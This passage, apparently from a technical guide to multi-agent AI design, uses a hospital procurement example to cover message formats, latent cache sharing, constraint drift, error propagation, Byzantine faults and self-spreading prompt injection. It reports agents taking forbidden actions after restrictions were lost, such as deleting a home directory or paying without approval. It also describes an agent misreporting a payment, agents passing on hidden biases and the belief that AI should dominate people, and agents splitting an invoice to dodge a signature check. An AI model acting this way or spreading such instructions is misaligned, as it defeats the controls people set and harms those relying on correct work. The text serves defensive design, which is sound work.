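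How designers divide the allowance among the senders also matters. In Chu and Shen's product-matching task, agents that wrote in turn shared 64 tokens, and the first got 21. Its three relevant facts would have fit in 19, but a cautious planning guide limited it to two. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 conversations with the larger main model, which got 53 of the 60 cases right. When two agents each had 32 tokens and could send four facts, the same model got all 60 right.

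### Using a complete message

A receiver can have all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly. When Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B the question and the full table of 1,024 entries in compact code, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 with the same prompts when they raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. A compact code saves bandwidth, but the receiver may need more reasoning tokens to decode it.

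Long messages in ordinary language can be hard to use as well. In the maze experiments, Shi and colleagues also let agents pass on their full responses, including their reasoning. The agents solved almost no mazes this way, although one of the two models, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve more than 85% of them alone when it saw the whole maze. Adding a full explanation to a short message may therefore do more harm than good, so designers should first test the effect on the receiving model.

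Repetition can mislead a receiver too. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) advises against presenting the number of agents that have stated a fact as evidence for it when the sources are not independent. If the intake agent writes "40 units" and the coordinator and finance agent both repeat it, three agents have stated the number but only one has read the email. Agents should name the record each fact comes from so that the receiver can recognise copies.

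A receiver must also decide how far to trust a fact that only one agent reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle have found the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more trusting would help with hidden profiles but make them easier to deceive, and telling them to be more sceptical would have the opposite effects. At the hospital, it is better to check a decisive claim against the original record, if someone with permission to read it can do so.

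### Text or internal states

Agents that run on open models can also exchange numbers their models compute internally. A common choice is the key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for each token it has read so that it doesn't have to process the text again. An agent that receives the cache can continue as if it had read the sender's material.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested how much information the receiver gets from the sender's cache. In a system called LatentMAS, the sender read four invented pairs, each a name and a code word, and the receiver answered a multiple-choice question about one of them. With the sender's cache, the receiver (the model Qwen3-8B) answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from irrelevant pairs, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing among four options would give. But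 the receiver also got all 500 right when the researchers put the facts in its prompt as plain text, so the cache could not have outperformed text on this test.

On standard questions that the receiver could answer alone, swapping the cache for one from a different question made little difference. With Qwen models, the average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while swapping it lowered the score by only 0.4. A network can therefore score higher with such a channel even if the receiver learns nothing about the question from it. Evaluations of these channels should include the swapped-cache test.

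The technique is also unreliable across systems. With KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, accuracy on the invented pairs reached only 31% to 33%, compared with 22% to 23% with a mismatched cache. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that Cache-to-Cache, which translates between different models, conveyed the private facts.

The main safety drawback is that people cannot read these messages. When LatentMAS's receiver got a cache from the wrong set of pairs, about 64% of its answers matched that set, and a readable log would not have revealed the mix-up. Liu adds that an attacker who alters a state in transit or controls the sender could influence the receiver just as invisibly. Software can detect changes in transit, but it can't rule out harmful content from a genuine sender.

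Caches are also so large that they make the limits on leakage meaningless. Suppose a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes each per token in every layer. The cache for a 1,600-token email from a supplier is then 36 × 2,048 × 2 × 1,600 bytes, or about 236 megabytes. One cache could hold the 50 megabytes of purchase records that would take nine months to leak through the hospital's capped link.

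Liu recommends sending internal states mainly between closely connected agents that run on compatible models, when speed matters and nobody needs to read the messages. The transfer must also take less time than it saves. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the 236 megabytes take nearly two seconds, and the receiver could probably read the email faster. If auditors need a record, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the state and binding the two together so that nobody can replace one without the other. But it is hard to verify that the statement describes what the state contains.

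The hospital has no good reason to use internal states as messages. Its agents need short facts that fit into text, and the finance agent must not receive everything the intake agent has read.

### Which format suits which task

| Task | Suitable format | At the hospital | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether private facts match | The facts, in required fields | Units of a shortage and an offer | Designers forget a field |
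| Combining separate evidence about one outcome | Corrected probabilities and the shared starting estimate | Chance of a late delivery | The evidence is not really separate |
| Deciding what to check first | Confidence scores, used only as a ranking | Summaries for staff to review | Someone reads them as probabilities |
| Finding one entry in a long list | A question, then a short answer | Stock level of one product | The question gets lost |
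| Answering unknown questions about a small table | The whole table in a compact code | Which of 16 suppliers deliver on Saturdays | The receiver misreads the code |
| Passing on a final routine decision | A proposed action | Ordering an item on a fixed schedule | Doubts disappear |
| Choosing when nobody knows which fact matters | Facts and objections, then a decision | An unusually large order | Extra messages and delay |
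| Sharing a long record between copies of one model | Internal states with a readable summary | None | People cannot check the contents |
| Approving something with serious consequences | The original records | A payment above £5,000 | The approver has too much to read |

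## Keeping restrictions in force from agent to agent

A message can contain every fact the next agent needs but lose the instruction that limits what that agent may do. Suppose a hospital has run out of a drug, and a staff member forwards Halden Medical's offer of a substitute to the intake agent, adding, "Pay only after the pharmacist confirms." The intake agent includes this sentence in its summary, but the coordinator shortens it to "pharmacist to confirm" when asking the finance agent to pay £1,840. The finance agent assumes that someone else is handling the confirmation and pays, without any agent having knowingly broken a rule.

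### Constraint drift

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift, meaning that a safety restriction loses its force while agents carry out a task. By the paper's account, a restriction has force if the agent has it when it acts, it is attached to the permission the agent is using, software or people can check the action against it, and they can later reconstruct why the action was allowed. The finance agent still had the remark about the pharmacist, but it was not attached to the permission to pay.

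A restriction can be lost within a single agent's memory. When the agent's record nears the limit of its context window, the harness often replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions when given a prompt such as "continue", and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so an agent may also ignore a restriction that is in its context.

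In a larger set of tests, with records of 100,000 tokens or more, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. The researchers then had a small model read only the user's messages and copy each restriction into a separate list, which software attached to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the restrictions. On questions with two possible answers, 93% to 96% of answers respected the restriction, up from about 54%.

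Delegation adds places where a restriction can be lost, because each supervisor restates the task for the agents below it. For *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, agents could check suppliers' invoices and prepare payments but could not pay until the user approved. The agents had the tools for the reserved actions throughout, and no attacker was involved. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of equals in 0.7% and networks with supervisors in 11.7%. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision, as at the hospital, and 19.8% with three.

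More than 70% of lost restrictions were dropped at the first handoff, however many levels the network had. Deeper networks did not lose restrictions much more often, but they more often acted on tasks whose restrictions had been lost. Supervisors were still useful, since networks with them completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for networks of equals.

A strong supervising model is not enough to keep restrictions in force. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran every agent in the supervised networks, restrictions often disappeared, but the agents took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%, which testing Sol alone would not have revealed. Xu and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

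Restrictions are more likely to be lost when messages are short, because agents tend to drop them before facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise cases in which some facts came with limits on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well the summaries preserved each item, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

| Model | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
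|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The hospital's 64 tokens allow 45 to 50 words, slightly more than the milder of these two limits. The wording of the restriction also matters. When a message contained a sensitive fact without a restriction, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while explicitly stating that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2.

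The same kind of loss can block something that should go ahead. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied agents that check bank customers. In a network with an orchestrator, 22 of the 26 relevant facts found by a 32-billion-parameter model never reached the agent that needed them. With the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, 1 of 18 was lost. Some of the lost facts pointed to a risk and others cleared the customer, so the agents raised too few alarms in some cases and too many in others. At the hospital, losing the news that the pharmacist *has* confirmed would delay a payment that was ready.

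Restrictions must also cover the messages and tool calls through which agents act, since a check on the final answer comes too late. Li, Ma and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private data. Filtering final answers reduced the share of runs with a leak in the final answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% of runs still had a leak in messages between agents. Checking every message reduced that share to 3.3%, although the agents never had to work with the censored text because the runs were replays. For tool calls, it may help to remove forbidden actions from an agent's options. In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents overstepped their assignment only when the forbidden action was among those options. The hospital's harness could withhold the payment tool from the finance agent until the pharmacist has confirmed.

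### How a condition becomes a remark

The finance agent had the information about the pharmacist but still made the payment. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of failure in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using 1,296 three-stage trials. First, a reviewer with the full record recognised that a requirement had not been met, such as approval to share a document. Next, a model wrote a handoff. Finally, an executor chose an action using the handoff but not the full policy. The reviewer was right in every trial, so any later failure came from the handoff or from how the executor used it. The models were MiniMax-M2.7, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended thinking.

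| What happened in the handoff | Condition lost or weakened | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The condition passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| An existing plan put before the condition | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| A similar past case cited | 38.3% | 24.2% |
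| Summarising with fixed fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |

In one example, the handoff described a missing security approval as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the file anyway. Repeated summarising damaged more handoffs, but leaving approval to a later agent, as the hospital's coordinator did, led to the most forbidden actions.

The researchers created each type of handoff themselves and told the executor to treat it as authoritative, so these rates don't show how often agents write such messages unprompted. Across all types of handoff, including those that passed the condition on intact, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended thinking did so in 58.3% of trials.

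Sun and colleagues then tested which part of a condition is most important to keep in a message, using 64 matched trials for each repair to the message. Without a repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of trials. Restoring only the requirement (at the hospital, that the pharmacist must confirm) reduced the rate to 73.4%. Restoring only a label that the action must stop reduced it to 0%. The label doesn't include what the agent is waiting for, so a full record has four parts: the stop label, the requirement, who can satisfy it, and what to do in the meantime.

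Telling the executor to check for authorisation also worked, reducing forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% in a similar test. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, and any other agent that relied on them would start from the same mistake.

### What a signature can prove

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the sender's summary included every requirement. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, therefore combine signatures with a check of each requirement. The first agent copies each requirement word for word from the request and translates it into a condition that a program can test. For the hospital, the quote would be "Pay only after the pharmacist confirms" and the condition would be

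paid → confirmed

which is violated only if the hospital has paid and the pharmacist has not confirmed. Ordinary software discards any item whose quote does not appear in the request, signs the remaining list, and checks the signature when the list arrives. It then tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to correct it, after which the system refuses to act.

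The researchers compared this with plain structured messages, which had fields for requirements but no signature or check. The tasks were small and artificial, with three settings to choose and two requirements. The table gives the share of runs in which the system went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement.

| Situation and method | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
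| No attacker, plain fields | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| No attacker, signed and checked | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Message altered on the way, plain fields | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Message altered on the way, signed and checked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile line in the request, plain fields | 79.2% | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| Hostile line in the request, signed and checked | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

Without the signature, the checking software enforced the attacker's altered condition, and Qwen3-8B's violation rate after tampering rose from 0% to 79.2%. Across three kinds of attack on messages or agents after the first handoff, the full method reduced this model's violation rate from 69.4% to 9.0%.

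Much of the improvement came from the signed system refusing to act. With no attacker, Qwen3-8B reached a correct decision in 43.8% of runs under both methods. When an attacker altered the message, the signed system refused almost every time, so someone who can tamper with messages can still stop the work. The other two models made few mistakes with plain fields, and without an attacker they did slightly worse with the signed method because the software enforced requirements that the first agent had extracted incorrectly.

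The remaining danger is that the requirements can be corrupted before the software signs them. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a correct list of requirements, it never went ahead with a violation. When they instead added one hostile line to the original request, the first agent often dropped or changed a requirement, and the software signed the corrupted list. Extra checks before signing blocked every violation caused by these attacks but also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. This result is a best case because the researchers designed the checks with the same attack wording in mind.

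### One rule in two 64-token messages

The pharmacist's rule has to get from the intake agent to the coordinator and from there to the finance agent. The hospital could leave it in the free summary, as in the example. It could also add a reserved field to both messages:

HOLD: yes; until: pharmacist confirms; lifted by: pharmacy; meanwhile: ask staff

The intake agent fills in the field once, and the link's software copies it into the coordinator's message, so the coordinator cannot rephrase it. The field should appear next to the payment it restricts. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that a warning at the end of a message restored less caution than one beside the claim it concerned.

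A third option is to block payment for any drug in the payment system until a pharmacist confirms the order under their own login. The agents then need to send only the order number, which the payment request already contains.

Suppose 20 of the hospital's 400 monthly payments need a pharmacist's confirmation, and each agent that has to write out a restriction drops or weakens it 10% of the time. With free summaries, 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the restrictions are dropped or weakened by the time they reach the finance agent, or about 4 a month. With the reserved field, only the intake agent can make this mistake, so the number falls to 2 a month. The token counts are approximate because models divide text differently.

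| Remedy | Tokens in the first message | Tokens in the second message | Payments a month with no effective restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Reserved field | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Rule in the payment system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The field uses nearly a third of each message, which leaves room for a summary of the offer at about 30 tokens. There probably isn't room for a signature as well. The tag in Chen and colleagues' experiments has 64 characters, which could easily take another 30 tokens or more because they form no words. No model needs to read the tag, so the link's software should send it separately.

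### Which remedy to prefer

A rule in the payment system is the best way to enforce any restriction that a program can test, for the same reason that the £5,000 limit belongs there. But a rule about drug orders works only if the payment system can identify them. If an agent supplies that information, one wrong label stops the rule from applying to that order. An agent can also misreport its own state, which *Permitted but Unauthorized* identifies as a way to cause harm even after software has blocked forbidden actions. For instance, the finance agent might tell the coordinator that it has paid when the payment is still on hold.

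Some restrictions apply to a single order, so nobody will have programmed them in advance. For these, the hospital can keep the original instruction outside the network and have a separate component check every payment against it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this check reduced reserved actions with every combination of models and blocked at most 3.5% of the tool calls that the work required. The component uses a model to interpret the instruction, so the interpretation can be wrong.

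Agents can pass the permissions themselves down the chain. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes signed permission tokens that each agent can narrow but never widen. When Xu and colleagues tried a similar scheme, it prevented every reserved action but blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls, because supervisors could not foresee what later agents would need and passed on too few permissions.

If the hospital can do neither, it should use a reserved field, and sign it if anything between the agents could alter the message. The field is also useful alongside a rule in the payment system, because it lets the finance agent plan around the delay. It offers little protection if the intake agent fills it in wrongly. In the *Facts Without Rules* experiments, correct fields listing who could see each fact prevented every detected leak by the two main models, but when 30% of the labels were wrong, the models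 leaked in 11 and 15 of 48 cases. Unless software checks the field before payment, the finance agent can also ignore it.

Agents should use a free-form summary to pass on restrictions only as a last resort. "Do not pay until the pharmacist confirms" is safer than "pharmacist to confirm", but nothing prevents the next agent from shortening the first to the second. The hospital should rely on such summaries only for restrictions it could tolerate being broken, such as a preferred delivery day.

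## Arranging the links so that errors stay local

When agents pass information to each other, they tend to lose restrictions but often keep mistakes. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) notes that in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, one agent shared its findings along with a wrong idea of how the evaluation scored their task, and later agents accepted that idea. How far a mistake spreads depends partly on the topology. Dense links let other agents contradict a wrong fact, but they also give a harmful instruction more routes, so no topology is safest against everything.

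### Four topologies and the chain

Kim and colleagues compared four topologies (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid), which differ in who can catch a mistake. In the independent systems, one agent's mistake could not mislead another, but it went straight into the output because the final step joined the results without comparing them or taking a vote. In the other three, the coordinator or the other agents could check a result before the team used it.

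The table counts one-way links for five working agents, plus a coordinator where there is one. Kim and colleagues measured the extra turns in smaller teams.

| Topology | Links | Who can catch a mistake | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5, to the final step | Nobody | 58% |
| Centralised | 10 | The coordinator | 285% |
| Decentralised | 20 | Every other agent | 263% |
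| Hybrid | 10, plus some direct links | The coordinator and some agents | 515% |

Many networks also contain a chain, in which each agent passes its work only to the next. At the hospital, an offer goes from the intake agent to the coordinator and then to the finance agent. If the summary is wrong, only the coordinator could correct it before the finance agent acts on it.

### How errors add up

Suppose n agents each make a serious mistake with probability p, independently of one another, and one mistake is enough to spoil the result. All of them are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the whole fails with probability

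1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a coordinator catches and corrects a share d of the mistakes, each agent's effective error rate falls to p(1 − d), and the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives both formulas and applies them to three programming agents with p = 0.1. Their combined work fails 27.1% of the time, or 14.3% with a reviewer that catches half the mistakes.

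Now suppose the hospital adds a delivery agent and a contracts agent, which makes five specialists, and every order needs correct work from all five. With p = 0.05 and no checking, 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of orders go wrong, or about 90 of the 400 each month. With a coordinator that catches 80% of mistakes, 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% go wrong, or about 20.

The formula leaves out the coordinator's own mistakes. If the coordinator spoils 5% of orders, the failure rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁵ = 9.7%, about twice what the formula gives. The coordinator would have to spoil almost 19% of orders before the hospital did better without any checking.

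The assumed 80% catch rate is also generous for some kinds of mistake. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their runs as follows (a dash means they gave no figure).

| Kind of error | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | – |
| Wrong numbers, including unit conversions | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Missing context | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | – |
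| Coordination failures | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

Compared with independent agents, centralised teams had 66% fewer errors from missing context but only 21% fewer wrong numbers. If d is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the hospital's failure rate with five specialists is 18.5%, not much lower than with no checking. Confusing boxes with cartons produces a wrong number, so a required field for units would probably raise d more than a more capable coordinator would.

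### Why 17.2 and 1.2 can both be right

Kim and colleagues report how much each topology amplifies errors, and their best-known figures are far larger than these formulas allow. Relative to a single agent at 1, they give 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. But n agents can fail at most n times as often as one, and no team had more than four agents, so Banu warns against using these figures to estimate n or d.

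The figures are trace-level, meaning they come from the records of the runs. They estimate how much extra work failures between agents caused, based on the tokens spent. If a wrong stock count makes three agents redo their work before the coordinator notices, the figure rises even when the hospital ends up with the right order.

Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all tasks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same as a single agent.

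The ratios are low partly because the tasks are hard. When a single agent fails 53.4% of the time, even a team that always fails has a ratio of only 1.87. The hospital's trial agent got 12 of 100 orders wrong, so a team there could in principle get more than eight times as many wrong.

The trace-level figures are weak evidence about outcomes. The researchers used a single value for each topology across all six benchmarks, and these values did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included other features of the teams (p = 0.66). A designer can use the figures as a rough guide to wasted work, but should judge safety by how often the finished work is wrong.

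### The coordinator as a weak point

A coordinator that checks every agent's work can also pass its own errors to all of them. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one bad answer spreads. Agents running Qwen and Gemma models judged 1,000 cases on each of three questions, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. The researchers ran each network once normally and once after replacing some agents' answers with biased ones, then counted how many later decisions changed.

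Agents' decisions changed most in chains and rings, where each agent hears from few others, and less in networks with many links. In a star, a biased answer from the centre had a larger effect than one from an outer agent. Combining the agents' answers often hid the changes, so an audit of final decisions alone would have missed them. Some models adopted the bias, while others moved away from it. These agents could all see the whole case. The hospital's agents cannot, so they would probably find it harder to recognise a false message from the coordinator.

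A formal model in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) helps explain why an agent's position in the network matters. Each agent's belief settles between its own starting belief and its neighbours' beliefs. In a simple version with the hospital's original four agents, one false agent always reports 1. The three honest agents start at 0 and give equal weight to their starting belief and to the average of their neighbours' beliefs.

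| Network | Where the honest agents settle | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Star with a false coordinator | All three at 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Star with a false specialist | Coordinator at 0.2, the others at 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Every agent linked to every other | All three at 0.25 | 0.25 |

If each of the four agents is equally likely to be the false one, the average for the star is (0.50 + 3 × 0.13)/4, or about 0.23, nearly the same as with every agent linked. In this model, a star hardly reduces the influence of a false agent, but it concentrates the danger in the coordinator. That is an advantage only if the hospital protects the coordinator better than the other agents, for instance by having it accept only messages in a fixed format. The hospital also needs staff who can take over if the coordinator stops working, because the other agents cannot reach each other without it.

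### Agents that make the same mistake

The calculations so far treat mistakes as independent. Suppose five agents vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If all five always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single agent. If they copy one another in half the cases and answer independently in the rest, the majority is right 76.8% of the time.

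Shared mistakes also make agreement misleading. Suppose two answers are equally likely beforehand and each agent is right 70% of the time. A unanimous vote by five independent agents is then right 98.6% of the time, while a unanimous vote by five identical agents looks the same but is right only 70% of the time. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warns that shared models, context or sources can make agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

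Anthropic has seen agents running the same model make similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was asked to build something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

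These examples concern tastes and plans, and Anthropic did not measure how often the agents were wrong together. The company also expects agents from different owners to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories. But a hospital that runs four copies of one model should not assume that their errors are independent. It can test this by giving each agent the same 200 past cases and counting how many each pair gets wrong together. If each agent is wrong on 10% of the cases and the errors are independent, a pair should share about two mistakes, so fifteen would be a clear warning that the errors are linked.

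Using different models is the obvious remedy, but it can reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that ran only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. It may be better to keep the strongest model for the main work and use a different one for checking. Anderson recommends that monitors always run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from another model family.

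Running the checker on a different model is not enough if it reads the same flawed summary. The hospital's coordinator would receive only "40", without a unit, whichever model it ran on. Agents can also go wrong together because they all use the same misleading file. Anderson considers this a way for one event to affect a whole organisation.

### False messages and the rule of 3f + 1

A mistaken agent usually tells everyone the same thing, but a dishonest or hijacked one may tell different agents different things. Anthropic's test, in which one of four sources lied, shows that an agent needs overlapping reports to detect lies. Nobody told the agent that a source might lie. Anthropic compared the agent with a simple rule that ignored a source once it had contradicted two others. A contradiction with only one other source would not have shown which of the two was lying.

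The hospital's agents have almost no overlap. Only the stock agent reads the inventory, so no other agent can contradict a false count. Giving a second agent access would create an overlap but weaken least privilege. The hospital could instead have staff scan each delivery note and let ordinary software compare the quantities with the stock agent's reports.

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it can fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different receivers. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signatures, honest participants can be sure of agreeing despite f Byzantine ones only if there are at least 3f + 1 participants in total.

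Three participants are too few to tolerate even one faulty participant (f = 1). Suppose the stock agent tells the coordinator that 40 boxes are missing and tells the finance agent that 400 are. When the coordinator and the finance agent compare the numbers they received, the finance agent cannot tell whether the stock agent gave two different numbers or the coordinator is misreporting what it heard. With a fourth participant, the finance agent can go by the majority of three reports. Signatures relax the requirement, because the coordinator can forward the stock agent's signed message as proof.

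The hospital has four agents, just enough for f = 1, but the theorem assumes that all participants can reach each other directly. In a network with fewer links, each pair needs at least 2f + 1 separate routes. The hospital's specialists have only one route to each other, so a faulty coordinator can tell each of them something different without their noticing. The theorem also guarantees only agreement, so four honest agents can still agree on a wrong count.

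Identical models undermine the protection because f includes every faulty participant, whatever caused the fault. Suppose each agent fails on 5% of orders. If failures are independent, four agents exceed their limit of one faulty agent on 1.4% of orders, and seven agents exceed their limit of two on 0.4%. If all the agents run the same model and are misled by the same confusing emails, they fail together and exceed the limit on 5% of orders, however many copies the hospital adds.

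The design must also make clear who counts as a participant. Yang and colleagues point out that agents in some systems can start new agents or admit outsiders during a run, so the proportion of faulty members can change. If a hijacked agent can start ten helpers that each get a vote, it no longer needs to persuade the other agents. The hospital should therefore keep the list of voters in software that no agent can edit.

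### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Agents spread wrong facts because they accept them as true, and they can also spread harmful instructions by following them and passing them on. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent mistakes the instruction for a legitimate one.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed early on that such instructions can copy themselves through a network. One agent read a contaminated document, and others further along summarised and edited the results. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history, because the instruction then had to get past every agent in turn. Instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks than the stronger GPT-4o, but often only because it garbled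 the instruction or failed to act.

Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Combining the label with a second marker on text from other agents stopped every attack tested, although 76% succeeded when that marker was used alone. Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand and caution that automatically generated ones may get past such defences.

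*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas as well as instructions. Six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers told one of them to promote a belief to the others. They counted another agent as converted only if, at the end, its own notes clearly advocated the belief.

Concern for whales spread more easily than harmful beliefs did. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents wrote software for translating whale sounds and neglected their project. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, and that agent had to convert the rest, few agents adopted either kind of belief.

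In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their working memory after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. Infected agents passed on text telling others to carry out some action in 55% of meetings when it was in the file that the software loads into an agent's standing instructions, but in 17% when it was in another file. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible in this experiment as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model that resists harmful beliefs may still pass on instructions for harmful actions. Agents with a task of their own were less likely to spread the text, mostly because the task distracted them.

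The most effective defence was a short paragraph in each agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers tried to develop texts that could overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the text. The researchers had used an automated search to find texts that spread well, so their results show that such spread is possible but not how common it is. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such texts but no sign that any had been very successful.

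A warning may not help against influence that the agents can't recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents a hidden bias towards lions, which it passed on through seemingly unrelated text. After the conversation, the first agent was on average 20 times as likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, and the sixth 2.1 times as likely, compared with similar conversations without the bias. The messages in these runs never mentioned lions, so a filter for the topic would not have flagged them.

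The practical danger looks small so far. In a similar test with three agents, the researchers compared biases towards true and false answers. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The hidden associations differ from model to model, so a network of different models would probably interrupt the spread, which is another reason not to use copies of one model throughout.

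The hospital's 64-token cap should help against long texts because it forces agents to reword them. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas often became milder as agents put them into their own words. But a short instruction such as "pay this invoice today" fits within the cap, so agents can pass it on word for word.

Suppose a hostile email has taken over the intake agent, and each link passes on the email's harmful instruction with probability 0.3. In the star, the instruction reaches the finance agent with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If all four agents could write to each other, the probability over all routes would be 0.44. The extra links help honest agents outvote a false coordinator, but they would also make the harmful instruction almost five times as likely to reach the finance agent.

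### A link that can only stop a payment

The hospital can get some of the benefit of extra links without this risk. It can keep the star, let the stock agent read approved orders in the payment system, and add one link through which the stock agent can send the payment system only an order number and the word "hold". When the stock agent sees an order for 400 boxes but a shortage of only 40, it can stop the payment even if the coordinator is mistaken or hijacked.

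In the example with five specialists, the coordinator spoiled 5% of orders itself. If the stock agent catches 60% of these, the overall failure rate falls from 9.7% to 6.8%, or from about 39 orders a month to 27. The stock agent will catch fewer if it runs the same model as the coordinator and tends to make the same mistakes.

Because the link carries no free text, a hostile instruction cannot pass through it to the finance agent. A false "hold" can delay an order but cannot cause a payment. Staff should review every hold the same day, because a hijacked stock agent could otherwise stop every order and leave the wards without gloves.

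## Preventing and detecting collusion

The stock agent can now stop a wrong order, but it may not do so if stopping the order lowers its score. When the hospital scored all its agents on invoices cleared per day, the agents that should have checked each other paid an £8,200 invoice in two halves without a signature. Adding another checker doesn't help if it is also rewarded for letting the payment through.

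### Wanted cooperation and two kinds of collusion

Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on who wants it. The hospital wants its stock agent and coordinator to agree on how many gloves to order, but it doesn't want the sales agents of three glove suppliers to agree on a price. The two conversations could look much alike, so software can't recognise collusion just by looking for agreement.

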